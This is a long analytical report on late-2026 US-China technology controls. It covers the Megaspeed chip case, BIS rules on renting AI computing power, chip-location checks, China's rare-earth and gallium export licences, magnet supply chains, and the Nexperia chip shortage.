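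Megaspeed denies diverting chips. In December 2025 it said that inspections by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found "no evidence of any violations" (NDTV's *Megaspeed Reacts To Illegal Ops Allegations Amid Ex-Executive's Nvidia Links*). BIS has not publicly confirmed this, and the two American departments described the case as a continuing investigation in November 2026. By then Megaspeed had hired a US law firm to count all its processors (The Straits Times' *Malaysian firm MSFusion, on US trade blacklist, denies equity links*). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that his company had already "counted every one" (Asianet Newsable's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Counted All GPUs At Firm Under Probe*). A count can reveal missing chips, but the remaining ones could still be moved later.

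The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when news broke that Huang had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. US authorities suspect her of spying for China, which calls the accusation groundless. Huang resigned on 12 November. Days after the chair said the board did not intend to bring him back, President Trump called into a board meeting and, by his own account, persuaded the directors to reinstate Huang (Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*). They did so on 23 November. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang (CityNews' *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO, president* (2026)). Huang told two House committees in writing that he did not believe he had given the woman sensitive information or that she had spied for China (444's *Az Nvidia szerint minden a terveknek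 megfelelően megy* (2026)).

The affair also exposed a dispute inside the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury, the State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had agreed for months that Megaspeed belonged on the Entity List, "but Commerce has the pen" (Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026)). Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies on the day of Huang's reinstatement. These were its first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The government had held back more than 100 other proposed listings, including those of DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

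One of the six companies belongs to Alibaba and had lent money to a Megaspeed subsidiary. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that Alibaba called its listing an error and said the company had never diverted chips. An Entity List decision is an administrative judgement and requires no conviction. By early December no court had found that Megaspeed diverted chips, and Singapore was still investigating.

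The listing may also have less effect than it appears to. Chris McGuire, the former US official who criticised the H200 approvals, pointed out that Commerce had not attached the special foreign direct product rule it normally uses in such cases, and argued that the listing would therefore hardly affect chips made in Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced AI chips and that officials will now refuse Megaspeed a licence by default. The omission matters mainly for weaker chips made abroad.

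### The rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued the rule that closed much of the rental route. The rule took effect three days later and applies worldwide. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to or for a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The National Law Review (2026) adds that this includes companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places, so a Chinese group cannot avoid the limit by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

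An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit of 12,000,000 equals about 760 H100s, or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 57 days on 2,048 H800s, and the same run would take five months on 760 chips. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to train a capable model slowly, but not enough to compete with laboratories that use tens of thousands at once.

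Linked data centres that pool their computing power count as one, so splitting the work between buildings does not avoid the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a non-Chinese customer acts as a middleman by training a model for a Chinese company. Chips that a data centre already owns come under the rule if it starts using them for a restricted customer.

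The rule requires suppliers to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers and who owns or controls those customers. If the centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use. Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video in an app, is exempt if BIS receives a report. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may benefit from this exemption, but it cannot use the exempt chips to train a chatbot.

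BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a licence regardless of the buyer. There are now about 45 such countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The table shows how the rule applies to some typical transactions.

| Transaction | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Singaporean cloud company buys H100s for its data centre at home | No licence | Licence |
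| An American cloud company buys H100s for its data centre in Singapore | No licence | No licence, but monthly reports to BIS |
| A German data centre buys H100s and rents 1,000 to a Chinese developer | Usually no licence | Licence |
| TSMC makes a 7-nanometre phone chip for a Chinese designer | No licence if an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip was below the limits | Licence, unless the designer has BIS approval or authorisation |

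The third row includes the word "usually" because BIS now says that an older rule already covered some rentals, including those where a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. Holland & Knight puts quotation marks around "clarification" when it describes BIS's reading, and companies that believed they were obeying the law may well dispute that reading.

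The last row concerns foundries and packaging companies, which put finished dies into protective cases and test them. The Foundry Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published as *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), let them clear a chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer by confirming, for example, that it had too few transistors to be a restricted AI chip. The new rule removes this option for designers from China, the five added countries and many others. Holland & Knight says Israeli designers also face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

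The same document formally ended the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already serve restricted customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS says it will judge applications case by case but has not explained what it will look for.

### Halted shipments

The rule affected phones before it affected many data centres. Within days TSMC and Samsung suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The suspended deliveries included phone processors, which an industry source expected Washington to approve, though the source thought the wait could delay production. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026) explains that a packaging company's confirmation is no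 longer enough, even for a chip that will only be used in a phone.

TSMC also held back shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied, according to a Nikkei Asia report described in The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC has not confirmed this. The 14- and 16-nanometre chip technology is about ten years old and is also used in televisions and cars, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*.

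On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told Dell, Super Micro and other manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The halt may be temporary. Banks stopped providing about $500 million of credit for Aolani, a Singaporean company that had planned to rent computing power to ByteDance. An executive at another cloud provider complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence while the 90 days were running out, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia halts server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026). These reports show that the rule quickly disrupted the rental business, but much of that business could return if BIS grants many licences.

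### Checking where a chip is

The November rule relies on what companies say about their customers. Congress is considering a way to check one part of this directly, by having chips report their location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. The server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which sets an upper limit on how far away the chip can be:

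greatest distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second / 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away, so it could be in Johor but not in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light allows. A slow reply is weaker evidence of location because network congestion can also cause it. A chip that stops replying could be in China, broken or disconnected, and someone would have to check in person to find out.

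This method could have helped investigators in cases such as Megaspeed's, where they had to rely on inspections. It would not detect renting, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is.

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some protection against diversion and let the Commerce Department choose between location signals, inspections and other methods. Writing as a non-expert in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) identifies a real weakness in the version a House committee passed in March. That version calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced, so a company could move or replace equipment before the inspectors arrive. It also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

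The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could implement them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia had confirmed in December 2025 that it had built optional software for customers that could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 it said that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. This makes the technical objection hard to sustain, but there is still a commercial one. Chinese officials reportedly already worry about hidden vulnerabilities in American chips, and mandatory tracking would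 give them another reason to refuse legal sales.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. None of the three was yet law. The Overwatch Act would now ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China rather than face an outright ban.

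### What the limits have achieved

Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips. If smuggled chips provide a third of China's computing power, the share rises to about 8 per cent. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggling would put it at roughly 6 and 12 per cent.

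ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to computing power equivalent to 2.7 million H100s, counting chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western clouds. Nvidia produces that much computing power in about six weeks at its 2026 rate. Someone else at ChinaTalk estimated how much computing Chinese companies need for their work and got 2.8 million. The two did not share their figures in advance, but the second estimate involves a lot of guesswork, so the close match may be partly luck.

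Forecasts of new production show a similar gap. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing power as the United States in 2026.

The controls very probably caused much of this gap. Chinese companies were eager to buy Nvidia chips even after the limits had made them less powerful. About a million reached China legally in 2024, while Huawei made about 200,000, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Beijing has since restricted imports too, so it is partly responsible for the shortage in 2026. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 because they had spurred China's own chip industry (Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*), but in 2026 that industry still could not replace the chips China was unable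 to buy.

It is harder to tell how much the shortage has slowed Chinese AI. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that Chinese models lagged behind American ones, but it compared them only on cyber tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The lag may differ in other kinds of work.

Even a precise figure for the lag would not measure the effect of the controls. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year. A developer with a third of its rival's computing power would reach the same result a year later. If it could also learn from the rival's published research and train on the answers of the rival's models, the lag might be only four months, although the shortage of chips would be just as severe. American officials accuse Chinese laboratories of copying models by training on their answers. They also say that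 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. If so, its results partly reflect computing power that the controls failed to withhold. Chinese models might also have lagged without any controls, because American companies started earlier and spent more.

Chinese developers describe chips as a serious constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to research, while his own team used most of its chips to serve customers. Both men had an interest in blaming the shortage, but Lin's account identifies a problem that tests of finished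 models can easily miss. A laboratory may have enough chips to train one good model but too few for the experiments that would lead to the next.

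## China's licences for rare-earth magnets and chip metals

China limits American access to magnets for electric motors and to several metals used in chips and sensors, while the United States limits China's access to AI chips. The materials China restricts are cheap, but a motor factory that runs out of magnets has to stop. China earned $584.3 million from exports of rare-earth ores, metals and compounds in the first ten months of 2026, according to The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc* (2026), and almost 600 times as much from exports of chips.

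### Why small motors use rare earths

The force that turns a motor depends on its magnets as well as on the current in its coils:

force = strength of the field × current × length of wire

The most common rare-earth magnet, made of neodymium, iron and boron, has a field about three times as strong as that of ferrite, the cheap ceramic magnet in many loudspeakers. With ferrite, the same motor would need about three times the current to produce the same force. Because the heat in a wire rises with the square of the current, the motor would produce about nine times as much heat, and would burn out if it couldn't shed it. Designers who use ferrite therefore build a larger and heavier motor. The extra weight is acceptable in a water pump, but it is a problem in drones, which have to lift their motors, and in robots, which have to move the motors in their arms.

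Heat also weakens the magnet itself. An ordinary neodymium magnet can permanently lose some of its magnetism at about 80°C, and a motor under heavy load gets hotter than that. Magnet makers therefore replace a few per cent of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, which let the magnet work at 150°C or more. They use as little as they can, because both metals are scarce and expensive and make the magnet slightly weaker. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate even more heat, so missile makers use them in the motors that move the fins.

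### From ore to magnet

Rare-earth ore contains more than a dozen rare-earth elements, which are hard to separate because they behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A refinery dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the liquid with a solvent that takes up slightly more of one element than of another. If each stage improves the ratio between two elements by a factor of 1.5, ten stages improve it about 58-fold. Real plants use hundreds of stages because they have to separate many elements to high purity. Each element leaves the refinery as an oxide, usually a powder.

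A second plant turns the oxide into metal, often by passing a current through a bath of molten salt. A furnace then melts the metal with iron and boron to make an alloy. The magnet maker grinds the alloy to a fine powder, presses it in a magnetic field so that the grains point the same way, and heats it until they fuse. The last steps are cutting, coating and magnetising.

China accounts for about 60 per cent of the world's rare-earth mining, 91 per cent of refining and 94 per cent of magnet production, according to International Energy Agency figures in S&P Global's *Drones emerge as the fastest-growing REE demand segment* (2026). It also makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth metal. Its share of separation may be as high as 99 per cent for dysprosium, terbium and the other heavy rare earths, according to an OilPrice estimate cited in UA.News' *Pentagon to tighten requirements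 for origin of rare-earth magnets* (2026). That estimate calls for some caution because the owner of OilPrice, a website, has a financial interest in a company building a rival supply chain.

China's control lies more in refining rare earths than in mining them. If China mines 60 per cent of the world's ore and refines 91 per cent, it must refine at least 31 of the 40 per cent mined elsewhere, which is more than three-quarters of foreign ore. MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, sold most of its output to China until April 2025. A new mine in another country does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore still has to be refined there.

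Other countries once did more of this work. Solvay, a Belgian chemical company, was among the largest producers of rare-earth oxides, but it stopped separating them in France about 20 years ago because the business was "uneconomical", as Jacobs writes in *Missile-grade magnets at risk as China tightens grip on rare earths*. Refining needs a lot of acid and leaves waste that is often slightly radioactive. Chinese companies refined rare earths more cheaply and gained decades of practice.

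China's control over gallium and germanium also comes from processing. Gallium is a by-product of making alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and germanium comes mostly from zinc refining. Chipmakers use gallium in radio and power chips, while germanium goes into infrared camera lenses. Many countries have alumina refineries, but few recover the gallium, because the world needs less than 1,000 tonnes a year. China made 99 per cent of primary low-purity gallium in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Its share of mining for antimony, which is used in ammunition and flame retardants, was only 36 per cent, but it has a stronger position in smelting.

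### Four rounds of controls

China announced in July 2023 that exporters would need licences to ship gallium and germanium, days after the Dutch government published its controls on ASML's machines. The requirement covered exports to every country. It took effect in August, and Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month because exporters were still waiting for permission.

On 3 December 2024, a day after the American controls on high-bandwidth memory, China issued a notice restricting exports to the United States alone. According to the American law firm Pillsbury (2025), the notice bans exports of all dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. Officials are also to refuse licences "as a principle" for gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as industrial diamond, going to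 any American buyer, and to examine graphite sales more strictly.

Some banned metal still reached the United States through other countries. Reuters found that the United States imported about 3,800 tonnes of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico in the five months after the ban began, far more than those countries normally supplied. Metal is easy to divert because a buyer cannot tell from an ingot where the ore came from.

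China introduced the most damaging controls on 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on almost every country. Exporters now needed licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and samarium, and for magnets that contained them. Neodymium was not on the list, so exporters could still ship magnets made only of neodymium, iron and boron without a licence. They usually needed one for magnets that could withstand the heat inside a motor.

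The fourth round, on 9 October 2025, added five more rare earths, refining equipment, technical drawings, battery materials and superhard materials. It also barred Chinese citizens and companies from helping foreign rare-earth mines, refineries or magnet plants without permission. In 2022, the United States had similarly stopped its own citizens from helping advanced Chinese chip factories.

### The 0.1 per cent rule and its American models

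One of the October notices extended Chinese licensing to goods made abroad. Pillsbury calls it China's first attempt at such a rule under its export control law. A foreign company would need permission from Beijing to export a product from one foreign country to another in any of these cases:

- the product is itself a controlled rare-earth item from China;
- controlled Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 per cent of its value;
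- its maker used Chinese technology for producing or recycling rare earths or magnets.

The technology test works like the American foreign direct product rule, which covers a chip made in Taiwan because the factory used American machines. The value test is closer to the American minimum-content rule, but its threshold is 0.1 per cent, compared with the usual American limit of 25 per cent.

Suppose a $40 motor contains $2 of controlled Chinese rare earths. The rare earths make up 5 per cent of the motor's value, so it needs a licence. A $5,000 machine with one such motor falls below the threshold, at 0.04 per cent, but the same machine with three motors reaches 0.12 per cent and needs a licence. To work this out, the machine's maker would have to know what the motor maker's magnet supplier paid for its dysprosium.

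The two governments would also enforce their rules differently. Washington can concentrate on a few foundries that depend on American machines, spare parts and engineers. The Chinese rule would apply to thousands of companies that make motors, loudspeakers, cars and medical scanners, most of which have never dealt with China's commerce ministry. Beijing would enforce it mainly by refusing further magnets to companies that broke it. That threat is serious while China makes 94 per cent of these magnets, but it weakens as customers find other suppliers.

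### What the customs data show

China's magnet exports fell to 1,239 tonnes in May 2025, 73.4 per cent less than a year earlier, according to S&P Global (2026). Shipments to the United States fell much further, to 46.4 tonnes, as MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reports. That was 92 per cent below their monthly average in the first seven months of 2024.

The shortage disrupted factories within weeks. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May for lack of magnets, Suzuki suspended production of its Swift car in Japan, and European parts suppliers shut several production lines. China required licences for these sales rather than banning them, and its rules give officials up to 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide on each application. Deliveries would have paused even if officials had approved every one, and many car-part makers keep only a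 few weeks of magnets in stock.

The fall was also larger than the rules required, since the April controls cover only some magnets. Exporters probably held back exempt magnets too, because they look the same as controlled ones and a mistake could bring a penalty.

Trade recovered after American and Chinese negotiators met in London in June. China's magnet exports to the United States rose to 619 tonnes in July, according to Bloomberg Government's *China's Magnet Exports to US Hit Six-Month High After Truce* (2025). The October figures in the table below come from Lv and Jackson's *China's October rare earth magnet exports fall, but US shipments surge* (2025), and the September 2026 figures come from 최's *중 희토류 영구자석 수출 EU·미국 늘리고 일본은 19% 감축* (2026).

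| Month | Magnet exports to all countries, tonnes | To the United States, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,239 | 46 |
| October 2025 | 5,473 | 656 |
| August 2026 | about 5,010 | 512 |
| September 2026 | 6,165 | 604 |

Most countries now receive more Chinese magnets than before the controls. Exports to the European Union were about 17 per cent higher in the first seven months of 2026 than in the same period of 2024, and exports to India 39 per cent higher, according to Silverado (2026), a Washington policy group. Exports to the United States fell 16 per cent, from 4,212 tonnes to 3,521.

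Weak American demand could explain part of that gap, and importers may have built up stocks late in 2025. But US officials blame slow licensing, and the consultancy Capital Economics told the Financial Times that China seemed "willing to test the limits of the truce". China's treatment of Japan makes slow licensing a more plausible explanation. Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's magnet exports hit record highs* that China tightened its restrictions on Japanese buyers in January 2026, after Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made remarks about Taiwan. In September Japan received 172 tonnes, 19 per cent less than in August, while exports to the European Union rose by a fifth. Beijing had promised European buyers faster approval through a "green channel".

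China has exported the materials needed to make magnets less freely than the magnets themselves. In September 2026, its worldwide exports of controlled rare-earth metals and compounds were still well below their earlier levels, according to a later report by Silverado (2026). A foreign motor maker can therefore buy Chinese magnets more easily than a foreign magnet maker can buy Chinese dysprosium. Whether or not Beijing intends it, this keeps China's magnet customers supplied while making it harder for foreign magnet makers to compete with Chinese ones.

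The average price per tonne of China's rare-earth exports also rose, by about 60 per cent in the first ten months of 2026 compared with the same period a year earlier. China exported 8.7 per cent less rare-earth material by weight but earned 46.4 per cent more from it. Part of the price rise may reflect a shift towards more valuable elements.

### What the truce suspends

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. China suspended its October rules, and the United States suspended its rule on companies half-owned by listed parties. China set different end dates for its exemptions, and three older controls stayed in force.

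| Chinese control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium, 2023 | In force |
| Ban on dual-use goods for American military users, December 2024 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States, December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 | In force |
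| Five more rare earths, technology, equipment and the 0.1 per cent rule, October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

An American chipmaker that wants gallium still has to apply for a licence during the suspension. According to UDN's *陸鬆綁稀土輸美延長兩個月* (2026), officials judge the application under the ordinary rules and no longer refuse by default. A chipmaker that supplies the Pentagon may still be refused.

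The two governments described their deal differently from the start. The White House said in November 2025 that China would issue general licences, which would let approved buyers import repeatedly without applying each time. Pillsbury points out that China did not mention these licences in its announcements. A year later, on 6 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Vice-Premier He Lifeng that China had to carry out its Busan promises immediately.

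UDN, a Taiwanese news site, also cites an unnamed think tank's claim that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75 per cent in the year after the deal. That figure cannot be true of magnets, since the 604 tonnes shipped in September 2026 were only 8 per cent below the October 2025 figure. The claim may refer to metals and compounds.

Chinese commentators present the controls as a security measure. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, told the state newspaper Global Times (2026) that clear signals from the government let companies plan for changes in supply. Companies have had little time to plan, because the latest extensions last only two months. At the end of November, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, according to VOA (2026), and Beijing reserved the right to respond. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December,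 before the first suspension ends.

### Paying for a second supply chain

A new refinery or magnet plant outside China has to be able to survive price cuts by Chinese producers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, becoming its largest shareholder. It also guaranteed MP at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, the main magnet material, for ten years. The market price was then about $60, and at that price the government pays MP the remaining $50. A kilogram of magnets needs about a third of a kilogram of the oxide, so this payment is worth about $17 per kilogram of magnets. The department also promised to find buyers for everything MP's planned second magnet plant makes in its first ten years.

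Public money has also gone to processing. Jacobs lists a $150 million loan to MP, $80 million for ReElement Technologies in Indiana and a $22.4 million grant for a plant that the Canadian company Ucore is building in Louisiana. But the Australian company Lynas never completed the Texas refinery for which it received a Pentagon contract in 2023, and it is expanding its Malaysian plant instead.

New magnet plants will also have to find dysprosium and terbium. Before the controls, the United States imported only traces of either metal directly, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths* (2026). The country had few factories that could use them, and most arrived inside finished magnets. At the end of August 2026, dysprosium oxide cost nearly five times as much in Rotterdam as in China, according to the OilPrice article.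 If that is right, a magnet maker in Texas could struggle to match a Chinese competitor's price for heat-resistant grades, even with free electricity.

### The Pentagon's own ban

American law is also pushing weapons makers away from Chinese magnets. The Pentagon may not buy neodymium or samarium-cobalt magnets melted or produced in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. From 1 January 2027 the ban will also cover mining and refining, so a magnet made in Texas from neodymium refined in China will no longer qualify. The law firm Steptoe's *Executive Order Tightens Covered Materials Waivers* (2026) lists exceptions for some off-the-shelf products, electronic devices and recycled materials. Gallium and germanium come under the ban in December 2027.

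Contractors can ask for a waiver when they cannot find compliant magnets in time at a reasonable price. In July 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to limit these waivers, starting in January, to companies with an approved plan for replacing the Chinese material. The companies must also show "exhaustive efforts" to find another source.

Many suppliers will miss the deadline. The Aerospace Industries Association, an American trade group, surveyed its members and does not expect much suitable capacity before 2028, according to The Vanguard USA's *Defense firms warn of Jan. 1 rare-earth magnet ban shortfall* (2026). Testing and approving a new magnet usually takes another 12 to 24 months, so the first would go into weapons in 2029 or 2030. The group has an interest in easier rules, but the F-35 fighter is evidence for its case. The Pentagon eventually issued a waiver after Lockheed Martin disclosed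 that the aircraft contained Chinese magnets.

It seems likely to do so again. In early December, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon officials had privately told large contractors to expect waivers in urgent cases. Suppliers had warned that without Chinese materials they could not deliver missiles, ammunition and engines, including some for the war with Iran. According to Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026), which summarises the report, the Pentagon had asked for softer wording in Trump's order and the White House had refused.

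Shares in MP fell by as much as 9 per cent after the news, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *أمريكا تسمح باستخدام المعادن الحيوية الصينية رغم حظر ترمب* (2026). Investors had reason to sell, because each waiver lets a customer put off buying from a new American plant. A strict ban would give those plants customers but could stop missile production if they are not yet ready. An American waiver also doesn't lift China's ban on selling dual-use goods to American military users, so a contractor with a waiver may find that no Chinese supplier can legally fill its order.

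### An old stockpile of samarium

China supplies nearly all of the world's samarium, so the licence requirement it introduced in April 2025 put American missile makers at risk. Arnold Magnetic Technologies, which makes samarium-cobalt magnets in New York State, had stored more than a year's supply before the controls began. As its stock shrank, the company joined other buyers in a deal for samarium nitrate that Solvay had kept at its French factory for decades.

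Solvay still had the equipment to refine the nitrate. Less Common Metals, a British company near Liverpool, turns the refined material into metal in an old furnace. The company's chairman, Grant Smith, organised the buyers because no single order was large enough to justify processing the whole stockpile. He expected the stockpile to last his American defence customers for more than a year.

The two stocks together should last Arnold at least until the spring of 2027. Lynas planned to start separating samarium in Malaysia by April 2026, which could close the supply gap if the plant produces enough. The stopgap worked because missile magnets need small quantities, whereas the car industry needs more than any forgotten stockpile could supply.

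### Motors with less rare earth, or none

Magnet makers can get much of the benefit of dysprosium with far less of it by coating a finished magnet with the metal and heating the magnet until the dysprosium spreads along the edges of the grains, where demagnetisation starts. Some motor makers also improve cooling so that they can use magnets without dysprosium or terbium. These magnets do not need a licence under the April rules, but they still contain neodymium, which Chinese companies also refine.

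A few carmakers make some of their motors without permanent magnets. BMW and Renault put coils on the rotor and run current through them to create the magnetic field. These motors work well in cars, where a few extra kilograms matter little, but a small robot joint lacks the room to fit the coils and their power supply and to shed their heat. Niron Magnetics, an American company, is developing magnets from iron and nitrogen, which are cheap and widely available. It has yet to show that it can make them in large quantities with the strength and heat resistance of the best neodymium magnets.

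### Ten months or ten years

In November 2026 Trump said the United States would "catch" China in rare earths within ten months. He may have meant mining, where the United States is strongest. Even there, American mines produced about 45,000 tonnes in 2024, compared with China's 270,000, so they would need to increase output sixfold to match it.

Magnet production is much further behind. American plants made about 300 tonnes of neodymium magnets in 2025, according to OilPrice. China exported that much every day and a half in September 2026, and it exports only part of what it makes. OilPrice expects American capacity to reach about 5,000 tonnes a year by the end of 2026, but a new plant often takes years to reach full capacity. MP Materials, Vulcan Elements and USA Rare Earth have each announced a 10,000-tonne plant, but all three plants are still only planned.

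At full capacity, the new plants would make 5,000 tonnes of magnets a year, about a tenth of the 48,000 tonnes that OilPrice says America needs. That larger figure probably includes magnets inside imported cars, appliances and other finished goods, which the plants could not replace. The United States received only 22,600 tonnes of magnets from China between January 2023 and April 2026, or about 6,800 a year, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy. The new plants could replace nearly three-quarters of the magnets that American factories buy directly from China, though perhaps not the heat-resistant ones.

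American plants may therefore be able to supply weapons makers and some motor factories towards the end of this decade. The wider economy would depend on China for much longer. The International Energy Agency estimates that even in 2035, all announced magnet projects outside China would together meet well below 20 per cent of demand outside China.

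## Nexperia and the supply of cheap chips

Dozens of companies make the simple chips that switch a motor's current, while few outside China make rare-earth magnets. Yet a shortage of chips from one supplier, Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, stopped car factories in late 2025. Nexperia had revenue of $2.04 billion in 2025 and only 9.8 per cent of the markets it competes in, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Before the dispute it shipped more than 100 billion parts a year, so the average part sold for about two cents.

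### What a two-cent part does

Nexperia makes mature chips, mostly diodes, transistors and simple logic chips. A transistor in a motor controller is a switch with no moving parts. A small voltage on one terminal lets a large current pass between the other two. A typical drone motor has three wires, and the controller connects each wire to the battery's positive side through one transistor and to the negative side through another. Each motor therefore needs six transistors, so a drone with four motors needs 24 and a humanoid robot with 30 needs 180.

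A diode lets current through in one direction only. When a transistor switches off, the current in a motor's coil cannot stop at once. A diode gives that current another path, without which the voltage would rise until something broke. Smaller diodes protect data connections from static electricity.

Power supplies also work by switching. An onboard computer that needs 5 volts cannot run directly from a 25-volt battery, so a transistor connects the battery for part of each cycle, and other components smooth the result:

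output voltage = battery voltage × share of the time the switch is on

Switching the transistor on for 20 per cent of the time reduces 25 volts to 5. The computer, however expensive, has no power without that transistor.

Other companies sell transistors of the same size and voltage, but an engineer has to test them before swapping one for another. The heat a transistor gives off equals the current squared times the resistance. At 30 amps, a transistor with a resistance of 2 thousandths of an ohm gives off 1.8 watts and one with 3 thousandths gives off 2.7, which may be too much for the circuit board. A replacement may also switch off too slowly. The controller leaves a tiny pause between switching off one transistor of a pair and switching on the other. If the replacement takes longer than that to switch off, both conduct at once and short-circuit the battery.

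Carmakers also require formal approval. AEC-Q101, the usual standard for these parts in cars, includes tests that run for 1,000 hours, about six weeks. The circuit board's maker then tests the board, and the carmaker has to accept the change. Even when many companies make a type of part, a particular board may therefore have only one approved supplier for it, which is why a company with a tenth of the market could stop a production line.

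### The affiliates rule

The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, but the listing did not cover Nexperia, a legally separate company.

BIS closed that gap on 29 September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Indirect ownership counted too (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If a listed company owned half of a second company, which owned half of a third, the third was also restricted, even though the listed company's indirect share of it was only a quarter. Wingtech owned all of Nexperia, so suppliers now needed a licence to send Nexperia any goods covered by American export rules.

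The rule applied for only six weeks before the trade truce suspended it. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), warns that BIS can bring the rule back without further notice and that exporters must still check who owns their customers.

### Three blocks in a month

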